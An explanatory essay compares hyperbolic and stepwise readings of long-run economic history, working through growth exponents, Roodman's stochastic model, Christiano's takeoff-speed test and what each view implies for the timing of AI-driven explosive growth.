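# Smooth or abrupt: what hyperbolic and stepwise readings of economic history predict for AI-driven growth

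## Two readings of long-run growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. According to David Roodman's 2020 study of long-run growth for the funder Open Philanthropy, GWP was about $74 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000. The world economy never doubled nearly that fast in ancient or medieval times, and its earliest doublings probably took millennia. On average, the larger the world economy has become, the faster it has grown.

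Some people who study long-run growth read the record as a single continuous curve, along which growth speeds up as output rises. Others see a few long periods of steady growth, with a jump from each period to a faster one. The disagreement matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence. Holden Karnofsky reports in *A note on historical economic growth* that most growth models imply explosive growth (gross world product rising by more than 30 per cent a year) if machines take over both research and the production of goods. Past accelerations are the obvious guide to how quickly such a change would come, how long it would last and how much notice anyone would get, and the two readings imply different answers.

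### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. An economy that goes from $100 trillion to $103 trillion has grown by 3 per cent. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double. It is about 23 years at a steady 3 per cent, about 70 years at 1 per cent, and less than three years at 30 per cent.

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same, so that every doubling takes equally long. The rate can be low, although in everyday speech "exponential" just means fast. An economy that grows by 0.05 per cent every year is growing exponentially, and doubles about every 1,400 years.

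Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate itself rises with output, so that each doubling is shorter than the last. A simple equation covers both cases:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s is a constant, and B is the growth exponent. When B = 0, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth. When B = 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 40 years, the next three take 20, 10 and 5, and the total time approaches 80 years but never exceeds it. Output in the equation therefore becomes infinite at year 80, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must stop describing reality before then.

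A growth mode is a long period, such as the foraging, farming or industrial era, in which the economy's doubling time is roughly constant. An economy that doubled every 1,000 years for several millennia and then every 20 years has had two growth modes. Growth is exponential within each mode, and the growth rate rises only in the transition between them.

The table shows how many years each doubling takes in three invented economies that start out alike.

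| Output rises from | Exponential | Hyperbolic (B = 1) | Two growth modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 to 4 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 to 8 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 8 to 16 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 to 32 | 40 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total years | 200 | 77.5 | 130 |

### One curve or several modes

For most of history, population growth accounted for most of the growth in output. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes living standards that barely rose for thousands of years and then climbed dramatically in less than two centuries. Population figures can therefore stand in for gross world product (GWP) until about 1800, and much of the debate about output began with population.

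Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compiled population estimates that reach back a million years. They show growth of 0.0045 per cent a year in the five millennia after 10,000 BC, a doubling time of about 15,000 years. The doubling time was about 1,200 years in the two centuries after the year 1, about 280 in the century after 1500, and about 34 in the 1960s. Growth was uneven, as population did not grow at all between 200 and 400 and shrank in the century of the Black Death.

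On the hyperbolic reading, these numbers are noisy points on one curve. The same feedback has operated since farming began or earlier, and the Industrial Revolution is a steep part of a curve that was already getting steeper. Roodman, the main recent proponent of this reading, fitted such a curve with random shocks added.

The stepwise reading is based on differences between ways of life. Karnofsky lists the usual phases: an extremely slow one before agriculture, a faster one that began around 10,000 years ago, and the modern one, which is about 200 years old and by far the fastest. Hanson (2000) gave this view its standard mathematical form, as a sequence of exponential growth modes. If he is right, a rise in output within a mode does not change the growth rate, and the next acceleration requires something new.

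### Where the hyperbola came from

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a short paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They proposed that creatures who can communicate form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may do better per head than a small one, and its growth rate may rise with its size. Biologists usually assume instead that crowding slows population growth, because animals compete for food and space.

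They fitted an equation of this form to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fitted growth exponent, B, was almost exactly 1, and the singularity fell in late 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. When B = 1, each doubling takes half the time remaining before the singularity. In 1960 some 67 years remained, so the next doubling should have taken about 33 years, very close to the doubling time implied by the population growth rate at the time.

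The exact day was a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. That date has now passed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation gave fairly accurate totals until about 1993 and then went badly wrong. For the start of 2020, it yields roughly 27 billion people. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the actual population in October 2026 at about 8.3 billion. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as Roodman notes, though growth in total output slowed less.

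Von Foerster's group had an equation and a loose story about coalitions. Kremer supplied an economic mechanism, and it needs only two assumptions.

The first concerns ideas. Inventing a plough costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population ten times larger produces ten times as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Hence

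growth rate of technology = g × p

where p is population and g is research productivity per person. The other assumption is Malthus's: when technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per head is back at its old level. Technology therefore sets the size of the population. How strongly it does so depends on land. If land accounts for about a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports roughly 3 per cent more people. Put the two assumptions together and the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the hyperbola with B = 1.

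Kremer tested this by regressing population growth on population over 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and the relation held when he excluded data from before 200 BC. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found faster technological change where the initial population was larger. This second test does not depend on the shape of a single world population curve.

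The argument does not depend on proportionality. Kremer also considers a weaker version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population (a B of two-thirds), which still leads to a singularity, but more slowly. His full model does not predict infinite population. Once technology advances faster than population can follow, income per head rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children, so population growth falls. Kremer, writing 33 years before the doomsday date, presumed that von Foerster's group had named it in jest.

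### Three senses of "abrupt"

Disputes about whether growth will accelerate smoothly or abruptly often conflate three claims. "Abrupt" can mean a break in the growth rate, where the rate departs from the path its past would suggest. It can mean a short duration, where the whole change takes only a few years. Or it can mean little warning, where the people affected have no good evidence of the change until it happens. "Smooth" means the opposite in each case.

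The growth rate of the hyperbolic economy in the table changes smoothly, because one equation holds from beginning to end. Yet towards the end, growth is abrupt in calendar time. Output takes 60 years to go from 1 to 4, and only 17.5 more to go from 4 to 32.

How much warning hyperbolic growth gives depends on what observers expect. Those who know the equation have decades of notice. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence of his day, could have predicted their date for infinite population to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But people who expect each doubling to take as long as the last will overestimate the time by a factor of two every time.

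A break in the growth trend can also happen slowly. Kremer puts the growth of income per head at 0.5 per cent a year at the start of the nineteenth century and 2 per cent at its end. If that rise was a break with the farming era, it took a hundred years.

### The dispute over the early record

The choice between the readings is contested largely because the data before 1700 are poor. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures nearly everyone uses, wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Both camps use the same data. DeLong (1998) built his series for world output from Kremer's population figures and estimates of income per head that begin only in 1820, and Hanson used DeLong's series, changing only the oldest entries. A single estimate can determine whether growth appears to accelerate. If there were 170 million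 people in the year 1, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year over the preceding ten millennia and by 0.061 per cent over the following fifteen centuries. If there were 255 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, which means growth slowed.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found "very little empirical support" for it. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined archaeological series, some of which infer population from radiocarbon dates, and found that the best-grounded datasets were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial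 Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains that rise at least as well as a long-standing trend does.

He also had doubts about Kremer's mechanism. The model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth with more recent data for a key parameter, and it probably overstates innovation's role in the growth of farming societies, which also grew by clearing land and spreading crops and animals.

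Garfinkel estimated the growth exponent B from population figures up to 1700 and got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. If the figures are reliable, this rules out B = 1, though he doesn't trust them much. The range is consistent with both exponential growth and a milder hyperbola.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath the review. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 may be worthless, but thought that discarding them would mostly leave people with their prior expectations. Even without those figures, he favoured continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer adjustable parameters than three separate exponentials and because growth kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better. He added that if a small group grows much faster than everyone else, the world total can appear to jump once the group becomes large, even though there was no jump within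 the group.

Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years would also produce rising growth after 1500, and that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas boosted population in a way that might reveal little about any underlying trend. He considered the two readings at least comparably plausible, given how little anyone knows.

Karnofsky thinks the historical record is a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration, and that perfect data might show a mixture of the two patterns. He also thinks it matters less than one might expect which reading is right. If growth has moved to a faster mode before, it could do so again, so a dramatic acceleration this century would remain possible even if the hyperbolic reading were decisively refuted.

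## How a hyperbola speeds up

If output follows the hyperbolic equation, today's growth rate and the growth exponent B are enough to work out a timetable for the whole acceleration. With g for the growth rate and Y for output, the equation is

g = s × Y^B

Anyone who knows the current growth rate can ignore the constant s, but B matters a great deal. Von Foerster's group and Kremer both arrived at B = 1 for population, while Roodman estimates about 0.55 for gross world product (GWP) since 10,000 BC.

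### From growth rate to time left

The growth rate g is proportional to Y^B, so when output Y rises by 1 per cent, g rises by about B per cent of its own value. Output grows at the rate g, so g grows at the rate B × g. This means that dg/dt = Bg².

This is easier to picture upside down. Take 1/g, which is 33.3 when growth is 3 per cent (0.03) and 10 when growth is 10 per cent. In an economy that obeys the equation, 1/g falls by exactly B every year. Plotted against time it is a straight line sloping down, and it has to hit zero. Growth is infinite when 1/g is zero, so that is the date of the singularity. Hence

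years left = 1 / (B × g)

At 3 per cent growth, an economy with B = 1 has 33 years left and one with B = 0.55 has 61.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that any positive exponent, however small, produces a singularity. (Under other equations, growth can speed up forever without reaching infinity, a case that Trammell and Korinek list separately in *Economic growth under transformative AI*.) But showing that B is above zero doesn't show that the singularity is near, because a small exponent pushes the date far into the future. At B = 0.1, the same economy has 333 years left. Garfinkel's estimates, which ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, therefore cover everything from no singularity to one in 67 years.

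The equation also implies that each doubling of output takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, or half as long if B = 1 and 68 per cent as long if B = 0.55. This is because doubling output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so growth is faster by that factor at every stage of the next doubling.

For the growth rate to rise tenfold, Y^B must rise tenfold, so output must grow by a factor of 10^(1/B). That factor is 10 if B = 1 and 66, or about six doublings, if B = 0.55. With a lower exponent, the tenfold rise in the growth rate takes longer, and the economy is much larger by the time it happens.

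In his Open Philanthropy study, Roodman fitted a hyperbola to GWP since 10,000 BC that reaches a singularity in 2047. On this curve, GWP is $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Between those dates, the time left before the singularity falls from ten years to one, so the growth rate rises tenfold. Output rises about 61-fold, which corresponds to a B of about 0.56. The curve reaches infinity sooner than an economy starting today at 3 per cent growth would, because recent growth has been slower than the model predicts from earlier history.

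### From 3 to 30 per cent

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) puts world growth since 1900 at about 3 per cent a year and considers whether it could reach 30 per cent this century. On a hyperbola, 1/g falls by B each year, where g is the growth rate. Between 3 and 30 per cent growth, 1/g falls from 33.3 to 3.3, which takes 30/B years.

The table follows two economies that start at 3 per cent growth with an output of 1.

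| Growth rate | Years elapsed, B = 0.55 | Output, B = 0.55 | Years elapsed, B = 1 | Output, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 24.2 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 42.4 | 8.9 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 51.5 | 31 | 28.3 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 54.5 | 66 | 30.0 | 10 |
| 100% | 58.8 | 590 | 32.3 | 33 |
| Infinite | 60.6 | Infinite | 33.3 | Infinite |

(These are instantaneous rates. An economy that held a steady instantaneous rate of 30 per cent would be 35 per cent larger after a year. Using annual percentages instead changes the times between rates by very little.)

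Growth stays modest for most of the wait. With B = 0.55, the economy takes 24 of its 55 years to go from 3 to 5 per cent growth, but only about 12 to go from 10 to 30 per cent. With B = 1, going from 10 to 30 per cent takes about 7 years.

How useful this warning is depends on how observers interpret it. Suppose growth has just reached 5 per cent in the B = 0.55 economy. Explosive growth is 30 years away, and output will grow 26-fold by then. People who expected growth to stay at 5 per cent would expect the same increase to take 65 years. They would have had 24 years of rising growth to learn from, but the rise averages less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, which ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide.

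### Christiano's doublings

Christiano (2017), in *Hyperbolic growth*, describes the same pattern using doubling times. From DeLong's estimates of world output, he lists the successive doubling times since the year 0 as about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20, with the latest taking more than 20. He thinks the "smart money" is on acceleration eventually resuming, and gives an example in which output doubles in 20 years, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and half a year. The 20-year doubling ends in 2025 and the half-year one in June 2043. These dates are illustrative, as he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

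His sequence is nearly a hyperbola with B = 1. Roodman's exponent gives a much more leisurely one from the same starting point.

| Length of each doubling, in years | Christiano's sketch | B = 1 | B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 10 | 10 | 13.7 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 9.3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 1 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Sixth | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Total | 38.5 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

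The historical doublings don't clearly favour either exponent. From the 1,000-year doubling to the 15-year one, each took on average 55 per cent as long as the one before, which corresponds to a B of nearly 0.9. Adding the 20-year doubling that ended in 1995 lowers B to about 0.7. The figures are also uncertain. Christiano chose the version of DeLong's series that leaves out an allowance for new kinds of goods, which lowers the estimate of modern growth. He said under the post that he hadn't checked the numbers closely and didn't know how DeLong had produced them.

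Christiano also suggests measuring history in doublings of output instead of calendar years. Measured this way, about half of history falls within the rapid accelerations around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so rapid acceleration looks fairly common. On a perfect hyperbola, every doubling multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, 2^B, whether it happens in the Stone Age or in the final decade.

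### The four-year test

People who work on AI risk use "takeoff" for the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. In Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because output would also have doubled over the four years ending with that doubling. Christiano expects the four-year doubling to come first, and he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

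Without random shocks, every hyperbola with B up to 2 passes this four-year test. After a doubling that takes exactly four years, the next doubling takes 4 × 2^(−B) years. At B = 2 that is one year, so the one-year doubling begins just as the four-year doubling ends. With a smaller B, the first one-year doubling starts later and the economy still passes. It fails only if B is above 2, because the one-year doubling then starts before the four-year doubling has ended. The estimates of B from population and output are all around 1 or lower, so a smooth hyperbola would pass comfortably.

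The size of the gap follows from the time left. Each doubling uses up the fraction 1 − 2^(−B) of the years remaining before the singularity, so a doubling that lasts D years begins with D / (1 − 2^(−B)) years to go. Subtract the starting point of the one-year doubling from that of the four-year doubling, take off the four years that the latter lasts, and the result is

gap = 3 / (1 − 2^(−B)) − 4

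The gap between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling is about 5.5 years for B = 0.55 and 2 years for B = 1. Both gaps are twice as long if the doublings take eight and two years instead. In Christiano's own sketch, the first four-year doubling also ends before the one-year doubling starts, but the gap is shorter, about 16 months if growth is steady within each of his doublings.

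An economy that passes the test for a "slow" takeoff can still go from doubling in four years to doubling in one within a few years. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, uses older definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By those definitions, the last stretch of a hyperbola is moderate.

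Christiano's main argument for expecting a slow takeoff is that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build, and a cruder version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. AI good enough to produce growth of 50 per cent a year should therefore come before AI good enough to produce 100 per cent, and he puts the likely gap at years, rather than months or decades. This argument doesn't rely on hyperbolas, but the hyperbolic equation gives a similar, slightly quicker answer. Going from 50 to 100 per cent growth takes 1/B years, which is 1.8 years for B = 0.55 and one year for B = 1.

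*Takeoff speeds* argues against people who expect a break in the growth rate. It describes their scenario as growth going from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30. A hyperbola can't do that, because it has to pass through 30 per cent, and at that point it is still 6 years from becoming infinite if B = 0.55, or 3.3 years if B = 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a fast takeoff, rejected this description of his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent until AI killed everyone.

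According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky responds to the argument from cruder versions by saying that some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, have no useful cruder version. Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. He doubts that AI is another, but still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

If output doubled in one year without first having doubled in four, that would be strong evidence against a hyperbola with any plausible exponent. If the four-year doubling did come first, that would be much weaker evidence for the hyperbolic reading over the stepwise one, because a shift to a faster growth mode could also produce that pattern if it were gradual enough.

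### Where the curve has to stop

Economists have long objected to models that predict infinite output. Robert Solow, whose growth model became the standard one, remarked that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and quite another to say it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". His own model avoids the problem because technology in it improves at a fixed rate however rich society becomes. Davidson considers the objection about infinite output in his full report for Open Philanthropy, and still concludes that explosive growth driven by advanced AI is plausible.

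Roodman similarly argues that the infinity shows where the equation stops being accurate, and that the equation may be a good approximation until then. It leaves out delay, for example. It treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that each spread around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt.

He gives an example in which the economy grows in generation-long steps. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of 1. Over a generation, reinvestment raises every input to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy adds 4 units to each input over the next generation. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Another generation takes output to 1,764. Growth per generation keeps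 rising, but output is finite after any number of generations, so reinvestment delays remove the singularity but can still allow extraordinary growth.

How far growth can accelerate depends on how long people take to adopt new inventions. As a rough guide, the equation can't hold once output is doubling faster than people can adopt the inventions that growth depends on. If adoption takes a year, growth could follow the curve until output doubles in about a year, by which point growth is above 50 per cent. If adoption takes ten years, growth would start to fall below the curve when it was only 5 or 6 per cent, and explosive growth might never happen.

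The other omission is energy and natural resources. Roodman added a stock of resources to a simulated economy that began in the Stone Age. Sunlight replenished the stock and production used it up. The extra input brought the economic explosion forward by a thousand years, but the explosion then exhausted the resources and output collapsed. He hopes this is unrealistic, and it may be, because the simulation fixes the rate at which output damages the environment, whereas people can switch to cleaner energy and use it to repair some of the harm.

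A limit on the size of the economy matters more when B is low. Suppose resources cap output at 20 times today's level. With Kremer's exponent, B = 1, growth passes 30 per cent when output is 10 times today's, so explosive growth arrives before the cap. With Roodman's, B = 0.55, growth is still below 16 per cent when the economy reaches the cap. Explosive growth therefore requires a far larger sustainable economy under Roodman's exponent than under Kremer's.

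Johansen and Sornette go further, writing that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", as when a substance changes phase. One of their examples is a coin spinning on a table. In the idealised mathematics, it turns infinitely many times in a finite period as it settles. A real coin spins faster and faster until friction stops it abruptly. Similarly, they expect friction and the Earth's finite size to round off the growth of population and output, after which a different regime would begin.

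They put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years. Their simplest fit to world population from the year 0 to 1998 gave 2078, with an exponent equivalent to a B of about 0.5. Adding oscillations to the curve produced the earlier date and improved the fit, but also added parameters to adjust. For world output, they fitted the curve to the logarithm of GDP, which implies even faster acceleration than the hyperbolic equation does. The agreement they report between population and the economy therefore supports any one equation less strongly than it first appears.

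The idea of a change of regime is also hard to test. Johansen and Sornette interpret the peak in population growth, some 80 years before their critical date, as a sign that the transition has already begun, but continued acceleration would also have fitted their account. They also leave open what follows the transition, and consider a severe recession, a move to a knowledge-based economy in balance with nature, and the settlement of other planets, which could start a new acceleration.

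The equation is therefore least reliable in the hyperbola's last decade or so, the stretch that is abrupt in calendar time. If the limits take hold late, the world goes from 10 to 30 per cent growth in about 7 to 12 years, but if they take hold early, the same curve could produce several decades of gently rising growth and then level off.

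## Chance, the slowdown since the 1960s and the way back to the curve

The timetables in the last section assume that nothing ever knocks the economy off its hyperbola. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions have knocked real economies about throughout history, so Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added chance to the equation. Put informally, his version is

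growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

The new constant δ allows for depreciation, such as the loss of knowledge, and he estimates that it is close to zero. The shocks occur at every moment and can be good or bad.

Because growth depends on the level of output, a shock has lasting effects. If a lucky century leaves output 45 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, the underlying growth rate is about 23 per cent higher (2.5 per cent a year instead of 2, say). The reciprocal of the growth rate still tends to fall, but no longer by exactly B every year, and a bad enough century raises it. The model therefore gives a range of possible dates for the singularity instead of one.

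### Twelve thousand years of data

Roodman fitted the model to 36 estimates of GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first is $1.6 billion, or 4 million people at $400 a year each, and the last is $73.6 trillion. After 1950 he used figures about ten years apart, because annual figures include recessions and recoveries that could lower the estimate of B.

For the period before 1500, he had estimates of world income per head only for the years 1 and 1000, plus an assumed subsistence income for 10,000 BC. Between those dates, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. This is probably wrong for the Black Death, which seems to have left the surviving Europeans richer. His series instead shows world income per head falling slightly between 1300 and 1400. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, which reduces the effect of their errors but doesn't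 correct them.

The fit puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the model's runs from 2019 reach infinite output by 2047, and Open Philanthropy gives this median date a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either side. Individual runs scatter more widely. The range also doesn't account for the effect of choices about the data. With annual figures after 1950, B drops to 0.43 and the median moves to 2073, outside the range. If the series starts a million years ago and keeps the ten-year spacing, B is 0.63 and the median is 2041.

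The date also moves later as more recent data are added. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, 31 years ahead. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, still 28 years ahead.

### Luck that looks like steps

Open Philanthropy shows 20 runs of the fitted model, all starting from the output of 10,000 BC. In one run, output reaches infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Every run uses the same equation and constants, so the differences are due entirely to chance.

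The fitted constants also show how much luck matters within a century. At the output of the year 1000, about $120 billion, the underlying growth rate is 0.2 per cent a year, or a little over 20 per cent a century. The shocks over a century are nearly as large, so output would grow by between 3 and 45 per cent in about two centuries out of three.

The real figures look much like this. In Roodman's series, output grew by 37 per cent in the eleventh century, by 21 per cent in the twelfth and not at all in the thirteenth. It shrank by 4 per cent in the fourteenth century and grew by 44 per cent in the fifteenth. The model can produce this pattern, which might look like a boom, a long stagnation and the start of a faster era, without any change in its underlying equation. A visible step is therefore weak evidence for a new growth mode.

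### More luck than the model allows

The Industrial Revolution is a harder case. Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and then ran it forward many times to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values. He repeated this for later dates, each time fitting the model to all the data up to the previous date. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, even though the fit included the rapid growth just before. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

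If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next. Any three given consecutive dates would all land above the 90th percentile about once in a thousand times. The percentiles pass a formal test for evenness, though perhaps only because there are so few of them. They fail a test for independence, because a pattern this strong would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Shocks in the model are independent of one another, so a century of good luck followed by decades of bad would be a rare coincidence.

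The tests also make it too easy to attribute the recent slowdown to chance. To keep the mathematics solvable, Roodman used a fixed formula for how the size of the shocks rises with output, and he warns that it may over- or understate how random history was. At 2019 output, the formula and his fitted constants give a typical shock of about 10 percentage points in a single year. In his data, annual world growth stayed between about −1 and 7 per cent from 1951 to 2019. If typical shocks were as large as 10 points, several decades of 3 or 4 per cent growth would be only moderately unlucky.

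The hyperbola fits far better than an exponential model with one growth rate for all 12,000 years, but nobody in this debate believes in that model. The comparison leaves out Hanson's sequence of growth modes, so it provides little evidence about whether the smooth reading fits better than the stepwise one.

Roodman, the main recent proponent of the smooth reading, concludes that the record contains "episodic patterns" that his model can't reproduce, and thinks nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past. Replying to Garfinkel's review, he accepted that accelerations may be best seen as episodic, and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are all over. He also said he had seen no simple equation that makes growth accelerate in episodes.

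### How far growth has fallen behind

Open Philanthropy's published line shows how fast the world economy would be growing if it had followed the historical curve. Output on the line rises 61-fold, from $500 trillion in 2037 to $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, as the time left before it becomes infinite falls from ten years to one. Since 61 is 10 to the power of 1.79, the growth rate at any point on the line is 1.79 divided by the number of years left.

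Output in 2019 was $73.6 trillion. The line reaches that level about 29 years before the singularity, when growth is 1.79/29, or about 6 per cent a year. The constants in Roodman's full model give about 7 per cent. Actual growth in the 2010s averaged 3.6 per cent.

The next table uses his data to break down growth since 1950 and compares it with the line's value at the level of world output reached by the middle of each decade. All figures are percentages per year.

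| Period | Population | Income per head | Output | Output growth on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 1970–80 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 1980–90 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 2000–10 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 2010–19 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

In the 1960s the world economy grew more than twice as fast as the line implied, and its growth rate didn't fall below the line's until the 1980s. Actual growth has fallen by about 1.5 percentage points since the 1960s, while the growth implied by the line has risen by 3.6 points. The present gap is therefore due more to the lack of acceleration than to the slowdown.

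The gap has probably widened since 2019. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund put growth at 3.5 per cent in 2025 and forecast 3.1 per cent for 2026, despite heavy investment in AI. If output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 2019, it is now around $90 trillion in 1990 dollars. At that output, growth on the line is 6.9 per cent, more than double the 2026 forecast.

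### Why the acceleration stopped

The usual explanation is that richer people stopped having more children, which broke the feedback between ideas and population in Kremer's model. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break to around 1880, when rising output stopped leading to more people in the leading economies. Poorer countries went through the same change later, and their catch-up growth helped keep world growth rising until the 1960s. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1950s and about half as many by the late 2010s. AI labour could restore the feedback if AI systems can replace workers and researchers, because an economy could then turn extra output into extra labour by building more AI systems, however many children people have.

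Slower population growth accounts directly for a little over half of the fall in output growth since the 1960s. It may also have held back income per head by slowing growth in the number of people having ideas, but the evidence for this is less clear. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while American income per head has grown steadily at about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. If new ideas depended simply on population, income growth should have slowed too. A possible explanation is that a growing share of people went into research. Davidson points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years.

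Some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation, and Open Philanthropy does not settle whether the one since the 1960s is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause".

### Restarting or returning

"Continuing the hyperbola" could now mean two things. In what I will call a restart, growth would start accelerating again from today's rate, as if the constant s had permanently fallen by more than half. In a return, growth would go back up to the rate that the old line gives for an economy of today's size.

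In a restart with the line's exponent of about 0.56, growth rises slowly and without a break, from 3.1 per cent in 2026 to 5 per cent in 2048, and doesn't reach 30 per cent until 2078.

Returning to the curve requires a break unless it takes decades. Growth would take about 32 years to rise from 3.1 to 6.9 per cent along a hyperbola with this exponent. If growth instead climbed steadily to meet the line in ten years, output would almost double in that time. The line's growth rate is higher at that level of output, so growth would have to reach nearly 10 per cent. The economy would then follow the hyperbola again.

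| Growth rate | Published line | Return over ten years | Restart from 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2011 | 2029 | 2048 |
| 10% | 2029 | 2036 | 2066 |
| 30% | 2041 | 2048 | 2078 |
| Infinite | 2047 | 2054 | 2084 |

(The years in the last two columns are illustrations, and they depend on the assumption that output is about $90 trillion in 2026.)

The return happens about seven years later than the published line because the economy has fallen behind it. The line passes through about $133 trillion in 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than actual output. To catch up by 2037, the world economy would have to grow by an average of 17 per cent a year.

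Roodman's median date of 2047 already includes an immediate return to the curve. In his model, the underlying growth rate depends only on the current level of output. The low growth of recent decades affects the forecast through the level of output it produced and through the fitted constants, but the model doesn't start from the recent rate. It therefore has underlying growth of about 7 per cent from 2019 onwards. Anyone who cites 2047 as the continuation of a smooth trend is forecasting that growth will double at once.

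Whether a return is plausible depends on why growth fell behind. If the cause was bad luck, growth should already have returned to the line's rate, because the shocks in the model don't persist. Four low observations in a row make that explanation hard to believe. If the cause was the broken feedback between output and population, growth won't return until something repairs it. AI labour might repair it, but the historical curve can't predict when AI will be good enough to replace people, or how quickly firms will then adopt it.

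There is also little reason to expect growth to return to exactly the old line. The constant s reflects, among other things, how much output it took to support another person and how many useful ideas that person had. AI systems will have different costs and abilities, so growth could end up well above or well below the line.

The restart also needs a cause. If extra output no longer leads to extra people, a larger economy won't start accelerating just because it is larger. Gradual adoption of AI could make growth accelerate again, but without something like it, growth might keep falling. In the conventional forecast that Roodman set out to test, world growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up.

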